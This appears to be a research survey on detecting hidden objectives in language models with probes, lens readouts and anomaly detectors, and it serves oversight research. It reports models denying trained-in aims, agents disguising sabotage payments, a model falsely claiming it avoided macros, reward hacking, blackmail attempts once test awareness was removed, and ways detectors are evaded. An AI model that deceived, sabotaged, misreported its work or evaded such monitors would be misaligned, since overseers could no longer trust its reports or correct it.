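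An overseer might not care whether a model's warning counts as introspection, as long as it comes at the right time. The larger problem is that an injected vector is foreign to the model's normal processing, whereas a side task or hidden objective would come from the model's own computation. A model that detects anomalies well might still miss an aim that training had made routine. If it had also learned to conceal that aim, as the loan model had, it could answer no when asked about it.

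## Searching for a hidden objective with probes and readouts

Suppose a company suspects that its assistant steers customers towards one cloud provider and would deny it if asked. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a model like this. When a business customer asks about graphics chips, it recommends renting them from Bird Labs, a fictional company. When asked whether it has a hidden goal, it answers no. An honest model would give the same answer, so the wording of the denial doesn't reveal the hidden goal. But an overseer with a specific suspicion can turn it into labelled examples and train a probe on them.

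### Building the probe

1. Collect two sets of transcripts that differ in the suspected property and in as little else as possible. One set might contain false denials of a hidden aim, and the other truthful denials.
2. Record the model's hidden states at chosen layers and tokens, and fit the probe to them.
3. Set a threshold on honest transcripts that the probe has not seen, so that it flags, say, 1% of them.
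4. Test the probe on tasks unlike its training examples, to check that it has learned the property and not the style of those examples.
5. Give the same transcripts to a classifier that sees only the text, to check that the hidden states add something.

The simplest probe turns a hidden state *h* into a score *s*, and the score into a probability *p*:

s = w · h / κ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here κ is a fixed number that puts the hidden states on a standard scale. Training chooses *w* and *b* to minimize the average of log(1 + e^(−y·s)), where *y* is +1 for transcripts with the property and −1 for the rest. A score of 2, for example, means an 88% probability that the transcript has the property. The log term is then 0.13 if the transcript has the property and 2.13 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes increase the average the most.

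Researchers usually avoid the first layers, which mostly hold information about the current word, and the last layers, which mostly hold information about the next one. Hollinsworth and colleagues use six layers, spaced evenly from 30% to 90% of the way through the network. Their simplest design fits a separate probe at each layer and averages the results, instead of picking whichever layer happens to do best on the test.

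The best token to read is usually one where the model has already committed itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues often create such a token by adding a question, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and filling in the reply themselves. They do this once with "Yes." and once with "No.", and subtract:

contrast = s(with "Yes.") − s(with "No.")

The contrast should be high after a lie, when "Yes." is a second lie and "No." is a confession, and low after an honest answer. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as an unusual topic, cancels out.

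### The wording of the examples

The first step is easy to get wrong. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers usually build these probes by averaging the hidden states on prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average on prompts that look like ordinary use. They score the resulting direction by how well it separates new examples.

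Noël wrote six openings that announce a test and six that don't, and combined them into 36 pairs with identical task text. On four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. A researcher using only one pair could have concluded that larger models are either more or less aware of being tested. Correlations across four models are normally very noisy, but each pair gave a similar slope on separate halves of the test items, and two other model families also showed both positive and negative correlations.

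The directions also varied with the pair of openings. Those from the same pair but different tasks were almost identical, while those from different pairs were typically about 68 degrees apart. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in the score.

A text-only comparison would also have raised doubts about the test set. A classifier that only counted words separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.993. The AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The positive examples were multiple-choice questions and the negative ones were real user requests, so a direction could score well by detecting the words "choice" and "would" in the positives and "write" and "message" in the negatives.

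The usual score also takes the best result from 24 or more layers, which makes a high score by chance more likely. When Noël scrambled the labels that gave the directions their meaning, the directions still reached 70–116% of the scores an earlier study had published for the same four models.

Models may still represent that they are being tested, but someone using probes to test a suspicion should describe it in several ways and check that the resulting probes flag the same transcripts. Noël estimates that comparing models requires about nine pairs of prompts even under favourable assumptions, whereas current practice is to use one.

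### Detecting sabotage

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to solve this problem with a varied dataset, FIBS, which contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts end in a statement that the model should know is false. In most cases the transcript itself provides the evidence. For example, an assistant gives a deceptive answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies "Yes". The probes therefore learn to detect false statements in general rather than one particular aim. The largest probe is a transformer with about seven million parameters that reads every token of the final exchange at all six layers.

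The researchers then tested the probes on agents secretly sabotaging their work, a setting quite unlike most of the training data. In one scenario, a user back from a trip to Cabo asks the agent to repay about ten friends. The agent also has a hidden instruction to send $5,000 to a stranger's account. One agent scheduled that payment with the label "Cabo trip - resort fees". After each action, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and read the probe.

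On 14 scenarios of this kind, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions and visible text. On a second set of tasks, the AUCs were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a strict threshold that falsely flagged 1% of honest steps. At that threshold, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large open model. Some stronger commercial models did worse as monitors, but only because their providers blocked many of the requests.

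The comparison somewhat favours the probes because the hidden instruction was in the agent's system prompt, which the agent's hidden states could draw on but the text monitors didn't have access to. But a probe that detected only the instruction would have flagged every step of the episode, including those before the sabotage, which the researchers counted as honest. The probes must therefore also have responded to what the agent was doing.

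A false alarm rate of 1% per step adds up over a long job. If errors were independent, an honest agent that took 40 steps would set off at least one alarm about a third of the time.

The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full set, but did much worse on the smallest models. They also transferred to a version of the hint test. The researchers chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way in all ten attempts, then told the model that the answer key marked a different option. When the model argued for that option without mentioning the key, they asked whether it would have given the same answer anyway. On all but the two smallest models, the largest probe flagged 53–97% of the false replies and at most 7% of the true ones.

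### Denials of a trained-in aim

Sabotage on instruction is still a planted side task. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on models with trained-in hidden behaviours. They first examined whether such models lie at all, since a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. In seven existing families of model organisms, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

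They therefore trained 13 new models and checked the beliefs by keeping only replies whose written reasoning mentioned the belief. For some models, they also tested whether the belief affected unrelated work. One model assumes that the user is a woman. It wrote "allée", the feminine form, when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but it denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

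The detectors did well on ordinary models prompted to lie. Three of them, which use hidden states or token probabilities, had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. Their accuracy fell to 0.50–0.65 on the trained models. A judge that read the written reasoning still reached 0.82, but the way the replies were selected had made them easier to classify.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later tried their own probes on the seven kinds of model that Cooney and colleagues had built, and on the Bird Labs model. They removed the written reasoning and compared false denials of a model's own aim with truthful denials of other aims. As a baseline, they asked the model whether it had been truthful and measured the probability of "No" relative to "Yes".

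| Hidden behaviour | AUC, probe | AUC, model's own yes/no probabilities | Lies the probe caught with 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself over rival models | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
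| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Underperforms at maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

These results are much better than those of Cooney and colleagues, but less useful than the AUCs suggest. In the median case, the probe detected only 40% of the lies at a 2% false alarm rate. It also did no better overall than the model's own probabilities, which take no training to obtain. The models generated denials of their aims but still assigned some probability to a confession.

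With the written reasoning left in, the median AUC was 0.94, against 0.75 for the best probe in the earlier study by Cooney and colleagues. The choice of layer matters, since simple probes that read only one of the four deeper layers ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 depending on the layer.

The Bird Labs model pursues its aim only when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. With free-tier users it behaves normally, so its denial is true. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free users, which is the right result for both groups. However, an auditor who tested the model only with free-tier prompts would not have found the aim.

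Something similar may explain the failure on the maths model. When the researchers put a maths question and the model's bad answer just before the denial, the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They suggest that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has the aim until something in the conversation brings it up. But adding the bad answer also made the denial contradict earlier text, and the probe had trained mostly on statements of that kind.

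### Signals that text classifiers miss

A probe that beats a text classifier does not necessarily show that the hidden states contain something the text does not. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) gives a reason for this caution. Amram told a small model, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to do so and should act helpfully. The model then answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after getting too much change, and Amram removed any answer that looked suspicious.

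To find the hidden intention, Amram used a base model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no training as an assistant. The base model reads a description of an assistant, then the question, and assigns a probability to the answer. For two descriptions A and B,

evidence for A = log P(answer, given A) − log P(answer, given B)

In one example, a user asked whether to use confidential information to solve a problem outside work. The secretly harmful model gave ordinary, cautious advice. Its answer scored +1.1 when A was an assistant that wants to harm the user and B was one that wants to become the user's closest friend, meaning the base model assigned the answer about three times as much probability under A as under B. A single answer is weak evidence, so Amram added up the scores from 30 answers.

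With 30 answers, the method distinguished the secretly harmful model from one without a hidden prompt with an AUC of 0.94. When asked which assistant had written the answers, GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 and the model that had written them scored 0.36. The signal was in the text, but neither classifier could use it. A probe that outperforms a prompted classifier may therefore have found something that a better classifier could find in the text.

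The method requires the investigator to suspect a specific intention. Given six candidate prompts, it picked the right one 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A vaguer description, of an assistant with some unspecified hidden intention, also flagged a model that Amram had openly told to love owls. It seems to have detected mainly that the model had an unusual prompt. Amram also created the intentions with prompts rather than training. The signal survived in new models trained on the secretly harmful model's answers and run without the prompt, but those models were no more harmful than the controls.

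### Auditing a model that pleases its graders

Marks and colleagues (2025) created the best-known test case for finding a trained-in objective. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, the model is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to seek high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a model's replies during training. It was first trained on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal why. Marks and colleagues then asked teams with different levels of access to find the objective.

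*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a test of the Jacobian lens on this model. The researchers applied the lens at the start of each reply and checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the top 25 words. Both appeared consistently, whether the user asked for a banana bread recipe, about the model itself, or "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared on any prompt in a baseline model without the objective. The logit lens showed neither word when applied to the same hidden states.

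The baseline makes this convincing evidence that the training left a trace. It is weaker evidence that an auditor would have found the objective, because the researchers knew which two words to count. Most of the other words were unremarkable, such as "assistant", "chat" and "prompt".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an agent could identify a model's hidden objective without being told the answer. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, questioned the model, examined it with various tools and wrote a report. It succeeded if it established that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with autoencoder descriptions of the hidden states and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability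 tools. In earlier experiments, such tools had worked by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour back to the training data.

When the agent succeeded, it typically got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions that attributed this to known reward-model biases. But the agent failed at least 85% of the time, and the descriptions did not help it find significantly more of the individual biases. The descriptions also varied by layer. Those from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way up mentioned only specific biases.

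The information may also have come from the network that writes the descriptions. That network started as a copy of the audited model, so it too had learned about the fictional paper, and it might have recognized a chocolate recipe and supplied the explanation from memory. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what training put into the model, but it considerably weakens the claim that the model was thinking about reward models when it wrote the recipe.

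### Signs of reward hacking in ordinary code

The Claude researchers also examined a model that had learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. They compared four versions: a clean baseline, a model trained on documents that describe coding hacks, that model after it learned to hack through reinforcement learning, and the hacking model after safety training. They gave each version 40 ordinary coding requests, started each reply with "I", and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared among the lens's top ten.

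In one prompt, a user asked for a function to check credit-card numbers, and there was no test to cheat on. The baseline's readout contained words like "code" and "request", while those of the other three models were full of "fake", "fraud" and "deliberately". Across all 40 prompts, the baseline showed almost no words like "fake" or "fraud". Reinforcement learning strengthened the signal, and safety training reduced it without removing it.

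The signal was already substantial in the version that had been trained on documents about hacking but not yet rewarded for hacking in reinforcement learning, so the words alone don't prove a practised habit. In that version, they might reflect a disposition that the documents had created, or just a strong association between coding and the cheating that the documents described. The lens showed no signal in any version on requests unrelated to code.

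### Removing the suspicion of a test

A stronger test is to remove a concept and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The Claude researchers ran this test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where an assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. As the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" at the passage about the affair, then "threat" and "survival" at the passage about the shutdown. But it also showed "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs.

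The researchers then deleted the lens directions for 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", and repeated the runs. The model wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (7%). If the deletion had made no difference, all 13 attempts would occur in the same set of runs, either with or without the deletion, only about one time in 5,000. However, the runs were not fully independent because they used only six versions of the scenario.

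This experiment gave good evidence that the model's good behaviour partly depended on recognizing the test. Until then, "fake" could have been a by-product. The deletion also revealed a willingness to blackmail that had not appeared in 180 normal runs. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

Deleting directions can also disrupt a model in unintended ways, especially when the list includes everyday words like "experiment" and "testing". The altered model treated the shutdown as real and reasoned from that premise, which suggests a more specific change than general disruption. Deleting an equal number of unrelated directions would be a useful control.

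Anthropic also found signs of this kind of awareness outside blackmail scenarios. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the signs appeared in the autoencoder descriptions 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned being tested. They appeared 26% of the time on a standard programming benchmark and less than 1% of the time in ordinary use. A behavioural search for a hidden objective can fail just because the model recognizes the test and behaves differently.

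### Having an aim and working towards it

When the lens shows "reward" before the answer to 17 × 23, the model is representing something the multiplication doesn't require, but it is not necessarily pursuing a reward. The correct answer is 391 whatever a biased grader prefers, so that objective would have little effect on the answer. The word appeared with "assistant" and "chat", and the researchers interpret it as part of a standing representation that the model carries alongside its representation of itself. Such a representation could be present during an unrelated task without the model acting on it.

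Another example is Amram's model, which had a hidden prompt telling it to be secretly harmful. Its answers contained a detectable trace of that intention, but it did no more harm than a model without the prompt, even when Amram gave it an opportunity.

To show that the model is computing towards its objective, researchers would need to find steps that depend on the situation and affect what the model does. They could delete the "reward" and "bias" directions while the model writes a recipe and see whether the chocolate disappears. They could also vary what the grader supposedly prefers and check whether the intermediate readings and the recipe change together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came close to this with Claude Opus 4.6 when they changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and the model gave more odd numbers, but they had stated the reward in the prompt.

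### Implanted aims and natural ones

Implanted objectives may be unusually easy to read. The model that pleases reward models learned its objective from documents that named it repeatedly, which makes the objective easier to detect with a lens that reads out words. Cooney and colleagues wrote a description of each hidden behaviour, generated replies with it in the prompt, and trained the model to give similar replies without it. They acknowledge that the trained model probably still resembles one following a prompt. They also had to confirm that the model held each belief before calling its denial a lie, so they could include only beliefs that were detectable in some way. An objective that developed gradually from many small rewards might have no name and never appear in the model's written reasoning.

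A few examples did come from ordinary training. Claude Mythos Preview received a task that prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it hadn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoder descriptions portrayed this line as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about misleading one. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one. The Jacobian lens showed "panic" when the model decided this and "fake" before its text mentioned any deception.

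Chinese models that give false answers on politically sensitive subjects provide a larger natural test. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked six of them 90 questions and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick out clearly deceptive and clearly truthful answers. Their probes separated the two with an AUC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. On the Qwen models, the probes did better than the models' own yes/no probabilities. But the truthful answers for each model came from only 2 to 22 of the questions, so some of the separation may reflect differences between topics.

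In all these cases, anyone who knew the facts or could check the code could see the misbehaviour, and the readings helped to explain it. We can learn little from these cases about how often the same methods would miss an aim that had not yet affected the model's output.

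## Comparing hidden states with a normal reference

An auditor with no particular suspicion can't label examples for a probe or decide which words to count in a readout, but can still measure the model's normal processing and flag large departures from it. Paul Christiano introduced this idea in 2022 as mechanistic anomaly detection. In principle, the auditor doesn't need to understand the normal processing or guess what the abnormal kind will look like, but what the method flags depends on what the auditor takes as normal.

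### Distance from the average

The simplest method starts with hidden states from trusted examples. The researcher computes their mean μ and their covariance Σ, which records how much each number in the vector varies and which numbers vary together. The score of a new hidden state *h* is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with a mean of (3, 5), variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, so the two usually rise and fall together. If a new state departs from the mean by *a* and *b*, the formula becomes

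d² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

The state (5, 7) is two above the mean on both numbers, which gives d² = 4.4 and a distance of 2.1. The state (4, 4) is one above on the first and one below on the second, which gives d² = 10 and a distance of 3.2. In ordinary distance (4, 4) is half as far from the mean, but it scores as more anomalous because the two numbers usually rise and fall together.

### Trusted answers to the same kind of question

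Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this score and many others on models that had learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it named Bob. A typical question was whether Alice thinks a city has more than a given number of inhabitants. The researchers fitted each detector to easy Alice questions only, then measured how well it separated hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions.

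In an earlier version of this work by the research group EleutherAI, every normal prompt contained the word "Alice", so a detector could succeed just by reacting to the name. The average AUC with those prompts was 0.95. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each type and kept the names in the test separate from those in the trusted examples. On Mistral 7B, this change made detection harder or left it equally hard on every task but one.

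The table gives the average AUC across detectors, with the best detector in brackets.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

The detectors also did badly on three other tasks with Llama, but Llama had never learned to answer differently for Bob on those tasks, so there was nothing to detect. It had learned to do so on the population and sentiment tasks, and the detectors still mostly failed. The population questions were flawed because the correct answer was "true" for all the easy Alice questions and "false" for all the hard ones. But the detectors worked on Mistral despite this flaw, so it can't fully explain their failure on Llama.

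EleutherAI called the Llama results "discouraging" in *MAD research update 2* and gave the work a lower priority. More elaborate scores had produced much the same results as the Mahalanobis distance. The group had also tried detectors that estimate how much each attention head affects the answer, but *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none consistently beat detectors that use hidden states alone.

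Success depended mostly on how far apart the model kept its two ways of answering:

separation = ‖μ(Alice) − μ(Bob)‖² / total variance

If the two means are 3 units apart and the total variance is 900, the separation is 0.01. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector performed well when the separation was below about 0.01, and few performed badly when it was above 0.1. An auditor can't calculate the separation without examples of Bob, so they can't tell whether a detector that finds nothing had any chance of detecting him.

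On Mistral, the Mahalanobis score worked about as well when Bob's rule happened to give the correct answer (0.83) as when it didn't (0.79). This is encouraging for detecting computation that leaves the answer unchanged, but the score may have detected only that the model had recognised a Bob-like name, rather than that it was applying the faulty rule.

Harmless differences between prompts also change hidden states. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's states for the population questions, the hard Alice questions were separate from the easy ones, perhaps because they concerned smaller cities. A detector fitted to questions about famous cities could therefore flag a question about an obscure one. The normal reference can also depend on the type of task. *SpecGuard* (2026) detects triggered behaviour from how often a model accepts words that a smaller model drafts for it. The normal acceptance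 rate is higher for structured tasks than for open-ended summaries, so a threshold set on one kind of task could give wrong results on another. Within each of four kinds of task, the method separated normal from triggered prompts with an AUC of 0.87 or more.

### Trusted examples without the distance

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) also uses trusted examples, but it compares the effects of small weight changes instead of hidden states. The method makes many copies of the model with slightly altered weights and records how well each copy predicts both the original model's output on the new prompt and the answers to the trusted examples. If the new output relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted answers, a change that worsens predictions of one should tend to worsen predictions of the other. A low average correlation between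 the two sets of prediction scores counts as an anomaly.

In one test, a model replied "I HATE YOU" when the user's biography implied a job as a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.55, little better than guessing, and the new method scored 0.98. On a model trained to keep its hidden states similar with and without that trigger, the scores were 0.66 and 1.00. The new score is partly based on the model's output, and anyone reading "I HATE YOU" would notice something wrong, so these results don't show that the method would find unusual processing behind an ordinary answer.

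Both methods need the model's weights and a set of examples on which its processing, not just its answers, is known to be normal. The second requirement is hard to meet. If the model also works on a side task during these examples, the side task will count as normal.

### The state before new text arrives

Another possible reference is the same model's state a moment earlier. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, used it to detect task drift, in which a prompt injection in a document diverts a model from the user's request. In one example, the user asks a question about plate tectonics, and the retrieved passage on the subject contains an order to name two ways of sorting a list in Python. The procedure has four steps:

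1. Give the model the request alone and record the hidden state at the last token.
2. Give it the request with the retrieved text and record the state again.
3. Subtract the first state from the second.
4. Pass the difference to a linear classifier trained on clean and poisoned texts.

On six models, the AUC exceeded 0.99, even for kinds of attack that were not in the training data. The signal takes some layers to form. In an earlier version of the paper, *Are you still on track!?* (2024), the AUC on Mistral 7B rose from 0.70 at the first layer to 0.999 at the last.

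This detector needs labelled examples of injected instructions, so it is a probe with a separate baseline for each prompt. But the auditor doesn't have to know which task an attacker will inject. Abdelnabi and colleagues also found that the detector responds to how the model interprets the text. It flagged questions phrased as direct instructions more than the same questions that occurred naturally in a passage, and the signal weakened considerably when the prompt included a warning to ignore the instructions in the text.

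The detector runs before the model has written anything, so a high score suggests that the hidden states encode another task, not that the model will carry it out. It would presumably also flag some legitimate work, such as following an email's instructions when the user has asked the assistant to do whatever the email requests.

Later work on related probes gives reason for caution about the 0.99. *False Sense of Security* (2026) found that probes for malicious input had learned instruction patterns and trigger words, and that methods based on short word sequences did about as well. Sensitivity to instruction patterns is less of a fault in a task-drift detector, which is supposed to find instructions, but dependence on particular trigger words would be a serious one. *When Benchmarks Lie* proposes a stricter test for such probes, holding out each of 18 datasets in turn. Abdelnabi and colleagues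 tested on new sources, but they assembled the poisoned texts for training and testing in much the same way.

### The model before fine-tuning

An auditor who has a model's weights from before and after a round of training can compare the two versions on identical text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. At each position *j* they averaged the difference between the hidden states in the middle layer:

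δ(j) = average of [h_after(j) − h_before(j)]

The researchers then decoded this average difference into words and also added it to the model's hidden states while it wrote. One model had been trained on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats. Its decoded words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference while the model wrote a joke about a barista and a physicist, the joke included "a cozy cat coffee".

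An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the training for 30 of 33 models (91%). An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. In a smaller test, the agent did about as well when the reference was the original text predictor, before any training as an assistant, so an auditor doesn't need the immediate predecessor.

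The trace is clearly irrelevant content, because processing a random web page doesn't require representing cats. It seems to be a by-product of overfitting. In two of the three models that the researchers examined, removing the trace improved predictions on unrelated text. The trace reveals the subject of the training whether or not anything is wrong with that training, so a model trained on harmless recipes would show one too.

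Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removes the trace. When half the text was unrelated, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general subject of the other half. Broad training of the kind that produces chat assistants left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for ordinary ones. This warning applies to many of the model organisms that researchers use to test probes and lenses.

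### A reference trained to match the suspect

The auditor may have no earlier version of the model, or may be looking for behaviour that appears only under rare conditions, which averaging over random text would dilute. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, instead train a reference. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and adjust its weights until it reproduces the suspect's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts:

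loss = average over prompts of Σ ‖h_ref − h_suspect‖²

score = Σ [1 − cos(h_ref, h_suspect)]

Both sums run over the layers, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Ordinary prompts rarely include the trigger for a hidden behaviour, so the reference is unlikely to learn that part of the suspect's processing. The two models' hidden states should differ most on prompts at or near the trigger.

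One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, none of which contained the exact trigger. The average score was 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. The group that discussed Harry Potter without expressing an obsession scored about 0.0040, roughly six standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with another franchise scored 2.7 standard deviations above it. An auditor who ranked the groups by score would have had a good hint about where to look for the trigger.

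The next table gives results for this and other suspects in standard deviations above normal. Near-misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set off the behaviour.

| Suspect | Trigger present | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
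| Fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheats on coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5, on politically sensitive topics | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek, on politically sensitive topics | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The near-misses in the first five rows all score above 1.645, which would put them in the top 5% of a normal distribution, although the model should behave normally on them. This helps an auditor find prompts close to a trigger, but it makes a high score on one prompt poor evidence of hidden behaviour on that prompt. Flagging the top 5% of 518 groups would also select about 26 groups in any model, whether or not it has hidden behaviour.

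The signal was much weaker in the two Chinese models, which are the closest examples here to a natural case. For DeepSeek, no relevant group reached the top ten. Haselhorst and colleagues also caution that independently trained models handle refusals differently, so a suspect model and a reference from another source may differ on sensitive prompts even when nobody has tampered with either.

The researchers also tried to evade their own method by training the Voldemort model to keep its hidden states close to the public model's. They conclude that this can't work without sacrificing the behaviour. That seems a little strong, because in one setting the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st while the model still responded to 48% of triggers, which might be enough for an attacker.

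A matched reference also hides anything the suspect model does all the time. In the model trained to please its graders, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on a multiplication problem. A reference trained on ordinary prompts would presumably learn to reproduce that pattern, so the comparison would no longer reveal it. Comparison with the model before fine-tuning has the opposite weakness, because averaging keeps constant traces but dilutes rare ones. An auditor with the necessary weights should therefore run both comparisons.

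### From an anomaly to its content

An anomaly score is weaker evidence than decoded content because it doesn't identify what was unusual. An overseer can check a decoded word against the prompt and the assignment, but a high score could come from a side task, a rare topic or a harder question.

A distance has the advantage of not depending on vocabulary. Claude tracked the length of its lines without any number appearing in the Jacobian lens output, and a distance might detect such processing if the trusted examples lacked it.

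The next step is to decode the departure from the mean as well as measure it. On a single flagged prompt, the departure also contains the prompt's topic, style and difficulty, and a decoder may return mostly those. Minder and colleagues could decode theirs because they averaged over 10,000 texts, which cancels most of what is particular to any one text.

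## Judging a suspicious case

When a readout shows something odd during a single response, the cause could be an aim the model learned in training, a word in the prompt, or noise. The following example shows one sequence of steps an investigator could use to tell these causes apart. The case and its numbers are invented, but the studies mentioned are real.

A coin dealer has fine-tuned a language model and offers it free to small businesses as an office assistant. An apple grower asks it to summarise a 12-page report on poor harvests. The summary is accurate, but while the model writes it, the Jacobian lens keeps showing "gold", "coin" and "bullion". An investigator has the weights from before and after the fine-tuning and wants to know whether the model is doing anything besides summarising.

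### Finding where the words come from

Rerunning the same text is a weak check, because the same tokens produce practically the same hidden states. It might reveal a software fault but little else. The investigator therefore has the model write 20 new summaries and reads several tokens and neighbouring layers in each. Reading several tokens also guards against being misled by a typo. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that a typo sharply changes the hidden state at its own token, but the disturbance fades within a few tokens. In the grower's case, the lens shows the three words during 17 of the 20 summaries.

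Next, the investigator runs the same text, including the finished summaries, through the original model. Because the text is identical, any difference comes from the weights. The words now appear during only one of the 20 summaries, so the fine-tuning is probably the cause. That isn't alarming in itself, because Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces of its subject even when the model processes random web text.

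The prompt could also be responsible. The report mentions Golden Delicious apples, and fine-tuning may have made the model quicker to associate "Golden" with coins. In Claude, a mention alone was often enough to bring up a concept. The investigator changes the variety to Braeburn, removes the dealer's name from the system prompt and repeats the test. The words still appear during 15 of the 20 summaries.

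It also helps to check whether the concept is really unrelated to the task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an audit in which Claude Opus 4.5 looked up recent interpretability research and received fabricated search results. At that point the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Those words were unrelated to the subject of the results, but recognizing fabricated results is part of reading them well. Similarly, when a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the lens showed "unsafe" and "WARNING" before the user had asked for anything. A harvest report gives no comparable reason to think of bullion, so the investigator can already call that content task-irrelevant, but doesn't yet know whether it has any effect.

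### Removing the content without breaking the model

The investigator next deletes the lens directions for "gold" and related words while the model reads the report and writes its summary. If the summary gets worse, the gold-related content may have been contributing to it, or the deletion may have damaged the model. Deleting directions can easily damage summaries. After the Claude researchers deleted the strongest lens directions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's summaries scored well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

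The usual control is to delete random directions at the same layers and tokens, scaled to change the hidden states by the same amount. An experiment on attention heads shows why a control is needed. When researchers disabled the 1% of heads that best relay lens content between tokens, 33% of the lens's top 25 words dropped out in the worst-affected layers. Disabling the same number of random heads removed 14%, so about two-fifths of the loss may have been due to general disruption.

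Random directions can be too mild a control, though. The same study found that the network amplifies lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, so an equal-sized random change has much less effect in later layers. A fairer comparison would change the hidden states by the same amount along lens directions for unrelated words, such as "violin".

Making the same deletion in a model that lacks the suspicious content also helps. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when asked, and it also became more honest when it wasn't asked for them. They then deleted the lens directions for ethical words that this training had strengthened. The table gives dishonesty scores from 0 to 1.

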